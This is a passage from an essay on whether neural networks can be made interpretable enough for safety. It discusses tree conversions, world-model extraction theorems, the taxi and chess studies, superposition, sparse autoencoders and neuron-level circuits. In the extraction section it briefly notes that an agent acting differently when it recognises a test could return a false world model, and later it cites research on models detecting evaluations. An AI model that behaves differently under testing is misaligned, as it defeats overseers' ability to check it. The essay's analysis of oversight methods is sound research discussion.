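- Otherwise, output 0.

The tree clearly shows that the network calculates how far x lies outside the range from −1 to 1. In a similar example from Aytekin, a small network that learned to compute x² becomes a tree with 16 leaves, which pruning reduces to five.

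Pruning works so well here because there is only one input, which rules out most combinations. But a layer of 64 units with at least 64 inputs can produce all 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 18 billion billion. A computer that checked a billion leaves a second would need almost 600 years to get through them, and 64 units is tiny by current standards. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020), which described an exact conversion two years before Aytekin's, lists this exponential growth as a drawback. The questions are also hard to read, because each one tests whether a weighted sum of all the inputs is positive, and for a photograph that sum could involve a million pixels.

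Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, used the same fact in reverse. They designed networks in which M units represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so they could train enormous trees without writing them out. In this sense, a network is a compressed tree. Writing out the full tree preserves the network's behaviour but usually makes the network harder to understand.

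### Measuring interpretability without a reader

All these judgments depend on what a human finds reasonable. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) instead examines how long a computer would need to answer questions about a model's decisions. It considers models that take a list of yes-or-no facts and return yes or no. In the next table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Slow" means no method can achieve this for every model, assuming widely believed but unproved conjectures are true.

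| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Single linear unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Slow |
| Do these particular facts guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | Slow |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Slow | Fast | Slower still |
| Given some of the facts, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes? | Fast | Slow | Slow |

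The results mostly agree with the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks, and they support the view that depth makes networks harder to interpret. With one further assumption and some limits on the weights, Barceló and colleagues proved that the first question is harder to answer for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. But one question is slow to answer even for a tree that anyone can inspect, and *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) warns against assuming that logic is easy to explain because it is visible.

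Converting a network into a tree gains nothing, because the times depend on the size of the model and even a fast method takes centuries on a tree with 2⁶⁴ leaves. However, the slow entries are for the worst networks of each size, and trained networks may be much easier. Barceló and colleagues present their measure as a check on common intuitions, not as the correct definition.

### A short program that is hard to predict

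Even a small system can be hard to understand. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a list of rules. With two symbols and five internal states, it needs at most ten rules. Some of these machines run forever when started on a blank tape. Of those that stop, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps, according to bbchallenge, an online project that studies such machines.

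A six-state machine has at most 12 rules, but the problem becomes much harder. In June 2024, researchers found a six-state machine they named Antihydra. According to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, finding the record for six states requires solving a problem about Antihydra that resembles the Collatz conjecture. That conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Although the rule is simple, the conjecture is notoriously difficult to settle.

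The rules of Antihydra, a Turing machine, would fit on a postcard. Each rule has an exact meaning, and anyone could carry out any step by hand. The machine is therefore about as decomposable as anything can be, but a person who has read all its rules still cannot tell whether it will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can settle this question for every machine. Engineers can avoid most such trouble by choosing designs they know how to analyse. But readable rules do not automatically make a system predictable, particularly if it applies them to its own earlier results for months.

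### Whether the labels do the work

Critics of neural networks often want to replace them with models that use logic, probabilities or explicit causes. Wentworth (2022) argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that these models look easier to understand only because people have given their parts helpful names.

Wentworth's example is a causal diagram in the style of Judea Pearl. The season affects how often it rains and how often people use a sprinkler. Rain or the sprinkler can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. If we replace the names with random strings, A affects B and C, either of which can cause D, and D causes E. A program that uses the diagram still does the same arithmetic, but a reader no longer knows what the diagram represents. It could also describe how the season affects someone's room temperature and exercise,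 how those affect their sleep, and how sleep affects their work the next day.

To understand the diagram, someone has to find out what each letter corresponds to in the world. Researchers face the same task when they try to establish that part of a network detects trees. Writing "tree" on a node doesn't make it respond to trees, and Wentworth thinks people are no better at checking what a node responds to in a causal model than in a network. Labels can also keep people from noticing that they don't know what the nodes correspond to, which is obvious when they look at a network.

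This is a good argument against trusting labels, but its title overstates the case. Suppose someone receives the diagram with random letters and a list of the five things it describes. Only two of the 120 ways to match the names to the letters fit the arrows, and they differ only in whether B is the rain or the sprinkler. Watching the weather for a few days would show which is right. Nobody could do this with a large network, which has no list of names and an astronomical number of possible matches.

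In a comment on Wentworth's post, Steven Byrnes agreed with the main argument but noted that a probabilistic model may need far fewer unlabelled parameters than a network for the same problem. If the model needs five and the network needs 5,000, the model is obviously more interpretable. If the model needs a trillion and the network needs a quadrillion, people can't understand either one, and it would be misleading to recommend the model as interpretable. The ratio is a thousand to one in both cases, so interpretability depends on whether the smaller model is small enough for people to understand. Byrnes expects that a probabilistic model at the level of AGI would have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections, which a program would have inferred from data.

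The limit for trained networks seems to be very low. Some of the best evidence is *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026. To meet ARC's demanding standard for full understanding, researchers must work out a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, rather than just running it on examples. They must also count, in bits, the coincidences that their reasoning relies on or leaves unexplained. The total must not exceed the amount of selection that training applied to the weights.

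A network with ten weights picks out the smaller of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 attempts. ARC's researchers derived that error rate by dividing the possible inputs into six regions and checking each one, much as Aytekin's tree does. Their reasoning came to about 40 bits, which they think meets the standard. They also more or less understood a network with 32 weights. In a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, they worked out what several units do but had not managed to understand the whole network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking them one at a time soon becomes impossible.

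However, the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. The researchers used what they had learned from the 432-weight network to build another by hand for the same task. The new network has 22 internal units instead of 16, and 726 weights, and it is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. Although it is larger, it is easier to understand because its builders decided what the parts were for.

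This suggests a better reply to Wentworth. When designers assign the labels, they can check them as they build. An engineer who adds a node called "rain" can connect it to a rain gauge, pour water into the gauge and see whether the node responds. If the sidewalk forecast later goes wrong, the engineer knows where to look. With a trained network, researchers have to discover which parts exist before they can test what any of them means.

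Like other tests, such checks can miss labels that are wrong outside the situations the designer tried. If "season" depends only on the month, it will be right in Boston and wrong in Sydney. Every node also takes effort to check, so checking is much less practical for a learned model with billions of nodes than for one that people write. Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest against a plan to learn an enormous causal model from data and call it interpretable because it has arrows. It is much weaker against a plan to have people build the model, if they can build one that is capable enough.

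### What Premise 1 needs

Premise 1 does not require simulatability. No one could follow every step of an agent that manages a company's purchasing, whatever its design. Antihydra also shows that following the steps may not be enough to predict the result. Algorithmic transparency would help developers predict how retraining will go, but they could understand the training procedure perfectly and still not know what goals a particular agent had learned.

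The premise comes closest to needing decomposability, and only for the parts of a system that affect its important predictions, its uncertainty and its aims. Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk because they had died less often in the records, but they had died less often because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have got less of it. A doctor who could see how asthma affected the model's predictions would probably have caught the problem without understanding the rest of the model. But the doctor would also have needed to know how the hospital treats patients with asthma, since the model contained no record of why they survived.

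A post-hoc explanation could do the same job if it stayed faithful even in situations unlike those where researchers tested it. People would also need to know when to stop relying on the model. *From Digital Twins to World Models* recommends methods that display the futures a world model predicts, show which parts of the situation most influence those predictions and estimate their uncertainty. When conditions become too unfamiliar, the system should stop planning with the model and hand over to a person or a cautious set of rules.

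For some purposes, a proof could replace understanding. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, with a 166-page proof. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed that the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. A proof that an agent will never cause a certain kind of harm could be just as unreadable and still give people what Premise 1 requires, because they would only have to understand the statement it proves. But that statement would contain terms such as "pedestrian" or "injury", and somebody would have to make sure that these correspond to the right things in the world, as Wentworth demands of the nodes in a causal diagram.

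## Whether an opaque network already contains a model of the world

Critics often defend Premise 2 by saying that neural networks only match patterns. On this view, a language model imitates surface patterns in its training text and contains no model of the world that anyone could inspect. Others think a network cannot predict text or game moves well without learning something about what produced them. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes this disagreement as still central to language research, with evidence on both sides.

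World models can be explicit or hidden. An explicit one is a separate component that anyone can query with a situation and an action to get the possible next situations and their probabilities. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), for example, a language model reads the rules of an environment once and turns them into a set of states and transitions, and a second program then learns to act by practising in that model. A hidden world model has no component of its own. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), training a network to predict its data can give it knowledge of objects, space and causes, but only as regularities in its internal activity. The pattern-matching defence amounts to the claim that networks lack even a hidden model.

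### What it means to contain a model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, made the claim precise enough to test. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera films the living room, and a network turns the images into commands for the motors. The network contains a world model if some simple function converts its activations, partway through that calculation, into the robot's position on a floor plan, and keeps giving the right position as the robot moves. Let w be the state of the room, α(w) the camera image, f₁ the first part of the network's calculation and φ(w) the true position on the plan. Then a simple function g must satisfy, at least approximately,

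g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

"Simple" often means linear, so g is just a weighted sum. A complicated g might compute the position itself, in which case its success would reveal little about the network.

Three further conditions rule out trivial cases:

- **Learned.** An equally simple function must not be able to read the position straight from the camera image. Counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough map of the world, so finding a map inside a language model does not prove that the network worked it out.
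- **Emergent.** The task must not ask for the model directly. A network that has to report its position will obviously contain its position.
- **Causal.** The network must use the model. Li and colleagues cite a network that Alec Radford and others trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers fixed that unit at one, the network wrote positive reviews, and when they fixed it at zero, it wrote negative ones.

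The definition does not use good performance as a criterion. A program could play perfect tic-tac-toe from a table of positions, and it would be odd to say that the table models the game. The definition also covers only states and leaves the effects of actions to later work, although predicting those effects is half of what a world model is for in a system that makes decisions. A vacuum cleaner could meet the definition by representing its exact location, without being able to predict where a left turn would take it.

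### What competent behaviour proves

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of tasks must have learned what its actions do. They did so by showing how to extract this knowledge from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- **Environment.** It has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one in full. The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes. Every state is reachable from every other, and there are at least two actions.
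- **Goals.** The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. A goal of depth n chains together up to n of these in order. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer.
- **Agent.** Given a goal and the history so far, it picks an action without randomising. On every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best that any agent could achieve. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible chance is 60%, the agent must succeed at least 48% of the time.

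Nothing here requires the agent to be a neural network, or to plan.

Suppose we want to know what a robot has learned about a sticky door, which opens with probability p when pushed. We give the robot a choice between two goals:

- Press the left button, then push the door N times and have it open at most k times.
- Press the right button, then push the door N times and have it open more than k times.

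After pressing a button, the robot can only keep returning to the door and pushing. It cannot affect how often the door opens, so its choice of button shows which result it treats as more likely. We ask again with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, until the robot switches from the right button to the left at some value k\*. A perfect agent switches at the median number of openings, which is close to Np, so k\*/N estimates p.

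An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. N pushes make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1, and in terms of depth the error is at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p = 0.2, N = 100 and δ = 0.2, the depth is 201 and the bound is √(0.32/160), or about 0.045, so the estimate must lie between 0.155 and 0.245. The agent has even less freedom than that here, because it may choose the less likely result only if that result is at least 80% as likely as the other.

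| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Button the robot can press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 36.2% | 63.8% | Right |
| 19 | 46.0% | 54.0% | Either |
| 20 | 55.9% | 44.1% | Left |

The switch therefore comes at 19 or 20, and the estimate is 0.19 or 0.20.

Even a poor agent's behavior reveals a model of the world if its goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9, the agent need only do a tenth as well as the best possible one, but the error bound still falls to 0.013 after 10,000 pushes. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the door opened once in 1,000 pushes, an agent with δ = 0.2 could treat this as impossible in every such goal with up to 810 pushes. The theorem rules this out only from 811 pushes, a depth of 1,623. The delivery robot in the earlier example should wait when the collision risk is above one in 1,000, so an agent could satisfy a demanding version of the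 theorem and still not know about a risk that should stop it.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified form of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

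### What the theorem leaves out

A second theorem in the same paper covers agents whose goals all concern the next step. Such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

The theorem also makes the large assumption that the agent sees everything. The hospital network described earlier went wrong because its records omitted how ill the patients were. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and may act at random, provided that δ is below one half. Strangely, the extended theorem holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. Such an agent can do as well as possible by wandering at random after its first move, and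 may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has.

Cifuentes attributes this to the goals being worded in terms of the true states. If they referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Developers mostly reward what they can measure, which is closer to setting goals about observations. The wording also explains why the theorem is so general. Choosing between "at most 19" and "more than 19" is a bet on a probability, and an agent that keeps making good bets must contain information about that probability.

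The proof shows that the agent's choices, taken together, determine the probabilities, but not that the agent stores them in one place or consults them when it acts. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that a companion theorem on causal models likewise leaves open how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally.

Richens and colleagues suggest that people could use extraction to make capable agents safer, since better agents would yield better models. The method is attractive because people word the goals, so the answers are in terms they understand, and nobody has to work out what each unit in the network means. But even the small test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and finding each one with 100 attempts can take up to 100 questions. For an agent that manages a company's purchasing, nobody could even list the states. The method also relies on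 the agent trying its best on every question, so an agent that behaved differently when it recognised a test could return a false model.

### What researchers have found inside

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi journeys through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. The best network made legal turns 99% of the time. But the map they reconstructed from its journeys included streets that do not exist, and they concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map. The result became a standard example of a network that performs well without understanding.

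Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's activations and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's current location from the activations at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network used this information, they altered the activations in 200 test scenes to indicate a different intersection. The network then made the correct turn for the new location 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the change and 8% when they inserted random intersections.

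The network made impossible turns because it lost track of its location. Its training journeys began nine moves from the destination, but destinations in the 2024 tests were typically 32 moves away. The network stores 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns, and far into a long journey the signal for the true location could become weaker than the signal for a wrong one. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

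This result clearly shows that a network can behave inconsistently and still contain a world model. But it does not show that networks generally learn good maps. The network with the accurate map was trained on random journeys, which reach out-of-the-way parts of the city. In a network of the same size trained on nearly shortest routes, only 17% of intersections passed the same 90% test. Records of sensible behaviour may be a poor way to teach a network what happens when somebody behaves differently.

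The evidence from chess is less favorable. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on lists of moves. Those with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary games. They then had all 24 play against a program that always chose the legal move most likely to lead to an illegal reply. Every network made illegal moves, and most did so in nearly every game. One trained on 16 million human games did better, making them in about 39% of games, but this rose to 86% when play began after 60 random moves.

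A simple function could decode the position of the pieces from these networks' activations, but the networks seemed to make little use of this information. In one experiment, the opponent chose moves that made the decoding as inaccurate as possible. When a network with plenty of training data then made illegal moves, the decoded board showed that at least 80% of them were illegal, so the network usually had the information to avoid them. But Balogh and Jelasity decoded the board only from the last layer. They may have missed a board in an earlier layer that the networks did use, since the most useful signals in the taxi network were in earlier layers.

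Language models show a similar gap between having information and using it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on an invisible grid and gave models a long random walk between neighbouring words. The models' activations came to reflect the grid's layout. Lepori and colleagues then gave examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked the models to apply it to a new word. Even on the smallest grid, the open models they tested got about 40% right. Some scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so they could follow the rule but struggled to apply it to the grid they had inferred. Leading reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better but were still unreliable.

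### Small models and readable models

Even if training did produce a complete and compact world model, its compactness might not make it easy to read. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) give a reason for doubt in *AI in a vat*. They studied simulated worlds for testing AI agents and asked how small such a simulation can be if the agent must never be able to tell the difference.

Many simulations can produce exactly the same results for the agent. The obvious way to shrink one is to merge states that always behave alike, which leaves the remaining states meaningful. But merging does not always give the smallest possible model. To guarantee the smallest model, the designer has to allow negative probabilities.

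For example, suppose a robot sets two lamps on or off and can then look at only one of them, after which both go off. An ordinary simulation needs four states: only the first lamp on, only the second on, neither on, and both on. A smaller simulation can replace "both on" with a mixture of the other three, weighted 100% "only the first", 100% "only the second" and −100% "neither", which adds up to 100%. In this mixture, the chance of seeing the first lamp on is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the same is true of the second, so every prediction is still correct.

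The smaller model uses less memory, but nobody can say what it means for the lamps to be in a state with probability −100%, and nobody can run the model by choosing a state at each step according to its probability. Rosas and colleagues show that any simulation with a finite number of states can be reduced to a minimum in this way, but the result may be impossible to interpret. For studying what an agent could learn, they recommend a model that groups together all histories with the same expected future. This is the smallest model whose state depends only on past events, and it uses ordinary probabilities, but it may need more states than the reduced model. Some models can also run backwards, which helps people trace how a bad outcome came about, but many cannot.

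These results concern simulations that people build, and Rosas and colleagues did not show that training pushes networks towards negative probabilities. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the shortest account of a system is the clearest. The taxi network has a milder form of the problem. It represents most of the variation among its 4,516 intersection patterns in 244 dimensions, so the patterns overlap, which obscures the map and causes some of the wrong turns.

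### Containing a model and exposing one

Premise 1 requires that people can inspect a system's model of the world, correct it and use it to check decisions. A hidden model can be accurate without letting people do any of these things.

Beckmann and colleagues found the taxi network's map because they already had a map of Manhattan. They sorted the activations by the taxi's true location and looked for the pattern that went with each location. Their correction also depended on knowing the true location. For an agent working on problems people understand poorly, there may be no known answers to check against, and the errors that matter most would be the ones people share or have never thought of.

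The chess networks are more encouraging for checking decisions. In that experiment, a program containing the rules of chess could have caught most of the illegal moves by comparing each proposed move with the decoded board, even though the network itself did not use the board. But the rules would have to come from outside the network. To check purchasing decisions in the same way, a program would need explicit knowledge of suppliers, contracts and people, which is much of what the critics want developers to build.

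An agent's hidden world model also reveals little about its aims. The extraction theorem assumes that somebody gives the agent a goal and that the agent pursues it. Extraction can show what the agent expects to happen, but not what it would try to bring about if nobody gave it a goal.

Premise 2 therefore still holds, because it is only the claim that a general-purpose network does not by itself give people a usable model. The idea that networks only match surface patterns is the wrong reason to believe it, and critics who rely on that idea make Premise 3 look stronger than it is. If the idea were true, no method could ever extract a world model from a network. But at least some networks do contain world models, so critics have to show that people cannot find them, or cannot find enough of them in time.

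## What researchers can read out of trained networks

Mechanistic interpretability researchers are best placed to disprove Premise 3. They try to explain a network by taking it apart. According to Anthropic (2023), they first have to choose parts that people can understand more easily than the whole.

Neurons, the individual units of a network, are the obvious parts to try to interpret. In each layer of a language model, a stage called attention carries information from earlier words to later ones, and then a bank of neurons processes each word separately. An active neuron adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to a running total, which later layers use. Researchers could label every neuron and then study the connections if each responded to one recognisable thing, but many seemed to respond to a mixture of things. The most famous example, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to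 both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

### Three features in two dimensions

For years the leading explanation was superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The idea is that a network can store more features than it has neurons if it represents each feature as a direction across several neurons instead of giving it its own neuron.

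Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations can be positive or negative, and must record whether a text mentions cats, cars or bread. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart:

- cat = (1, 0)
- car = (−0.5, 0.87)
- bread = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a text mentions more than one of these features, the network adds their directions together. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero.

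| Text mentions | Stored numbers | Cat reading | Car reading | Bread reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cars | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cats and cars | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered exactly, two that appear together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The scheme therefore works well if the features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in about three texts in 10,000.

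The units are hard to interpret one at a time. The second unit has the same value for a text about only cars as for one about cats and cars, and it is zero for a text about only cats, all three subjects or none of them. A real layer has thousands of dimensions and can fit far more directions than that at nearly right angles to each other.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It takes a layer's activations, x, turns them into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the list:

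f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Training adjusts all of them to lower the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the few largest entries in the list.

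The penalty matters because the same activations can have several descriptions. In the example, the three directions add up to zero, so (1, 0) could mean either "cat at strength 1" or "cat at strength 2, car at 1 and bread at 1". Both rebuild the activations exactly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the simpler one.

The autoencoder learns without labels such as "cat" or "car", so researchers have to work out what each entry in the list stands for. They collect the texts on which the entry is most active and use a language model to describe what those texts have in common. They then test this description on other texts, for example by marking some words and having a model pick out the marks that fit the description.

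Researchers were very hopeful about this method in 2023, but much less hopeful two years later. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams got different maps of the same model, and features turned out to be vaguer than their labels. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. When people used the maps for practical tasks such as lie detection, simpler methods generally did as well or better.

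A good score for a description does not prove that the network learned the feature, either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These copies could do nothing useful. For each autoencoder, they had a language model describe 100 randomly chosen entries and scored the descriptions. As a control, they gave the trained network random noise in place of words.

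In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smaller models, the trained network had an advantage. Heap and colleagues suspect the structure comes partly from the text. Text is sparse because most words are rare, and a random network may scramble it without destroying that sparseness. An entry that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe even if the network does nothing with it.

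The usual scores do not capture one difference between trained and randomised networks. In the trained networks, entries from later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of abstract concepts, while in the randomised networks they stayed tied to one word or a few. So trained networks probably do contain learned features, but a well-fitting description is not enough to identify them. Researchers also have to show that the network uses them.

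### Tracing a circuit

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They looked for the neurons responsible in four steps:

1. Measure the preference, m, as the model's score for "have" minus its score for "has".
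2. Run the model on this sentence and on a version with "secretary", and record how much each neuron's activation changes (Δv).
3. Multiply this change by the sensitivity of the preference to the neuron (∂m/∂v), which gives an estimate of the neuron's contribution.
4. Keep the neurons with the largest contributions as the proposed circuit.

These estimates can be wrong, so the circuit needs a test. Arora and colleagues fixed every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation and measured how much of the preference survived:

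faithfulness = (m with the circuit alone − m with no neurons) / (m with all neurons − m with no neurons)

"No neurons" means every neuron is fixed at its average. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with no neurons and 3.6 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.9. They then fixed the circuit's neurons instead and left the others free. If the preference falls to 0.4, the rest of the model can produce only a tenth of the original preference. This second test can show that a working circuit has a duplicate elsewhere in the model. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

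The model has about 459,000 neurons. About 200 of them scored close to perfect on both tests, averaged over four types of sentence, and about 100 were enough to control the verb. Worden's claim that any theory of a network must be as long as its weights therefore looks too strong, at least for single behaviours. But the tests covered only one small piece of grammar, in sentences that follow fixed templates, and left the model's attention stages running normally. When Arora and colleagues also tested the model's connections, they needed about 100,000 of them to get above 80% faithfulness.

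Arora and colleagues also traced how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model can go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it may simply have learned to associate Dallas with Austin. Through tracing, they identified 257 neurons that already had machine-written descriptions. They chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Dallas, one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Earlier researchers had found matching groups in a different model with a different tool, so the groups are less likely to be an accident of the method.

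The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Adjusting five of the six groups changed the answer in the way their labels suggested, but adjusting the group for the general idea of a state did not change it. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

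This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, which nobody could have learned from the answer "Austin" alone. But the explanation covers only 23 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers chose those 23 because their descriptions made sense. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Other researchers have tried to avoid this problem by training networks to be sparse from the start.

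### Whether neurons were readable all along

Arora and colleagues did all this with ordinary neurons, and the circuits were as small and accurate as those they built from sparse autoencoders. Using neurons avoids a weakness of autoencoders, which only approximate the network and leave whatever they fail to reconstruct unexplained.

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to propose superposition but now thinks it was largely a misreading. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects V shapes, which cats' faces and the fronts of cars share. It also describes neurons that first detect one thing and later detect related things too. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final layer of InceptionV1 was confusing,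 but when Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Each neuron has two poles because its positive and negative activations can mean different things. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit behind these estimates preliminary. The percentages depend on which activations are considered too weak to count and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

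Commentators compared the 90% with a 2023 project in which Cammarata and others at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of a model's neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, notes that the two figures don't measure the same thing in the same kind of model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* has a fairer comparison. The 1.7% was for GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model. That is still a large improvement, although the standard for counting a neuron as interpreted has changed as well as the tools.

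Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and doesn't significantly change the big picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The objection has some merit. People can find a common theme in almost any list if they try hard enough, so a proposed theme needs to predict something new.

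*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, tested such predictions on another Qwen model. The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, which increased the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. So people may be able to ignore most weak activations, at least for typical text. But if a model needed some weak activations for rare behaviour, say once in a million words, removing them would barely change the average error.

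AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. For a neuron that rarely fires, most passages flagged at that accuracy would be false alarms. If a neuron fires on 1% of passages and the model is right 95% of the time whether or not it fires, then in 10,000 passages the model will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its activations with ones guessed from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

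In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", which explains a mixture that would otherwise seem arbitrary. An automatic description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

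In the cases the study sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same moment about 1% of the time or less. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add unrelated concepts at different times. The study also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represent related concepts, so a fact can be readable even when it is spread across many neurons.

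### Full understanding or useful tools

Researchers who agree on these results may still disagree about what to do next. Cammarata hopes that understanding will build on itself, as in a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece limits where the others can go. If so, explaining a whole network could be easier than explaining only the parts that people care about. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is a well-defined question. This gives researchers who want to explain whole networks a definite target, but the explanations could still be long.

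The teams at two leading companies have nevertheless moved away from that project. In December 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was giving up ambitious reverse engineering. It now picks a measurable safety task and tries the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and develops more complicated ones only if those fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic research on whether models recognise when they are being tested, in which a simple adjustment to the activations worked better than complex methods. After interviewing Nanda, Robert Wiblin described the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

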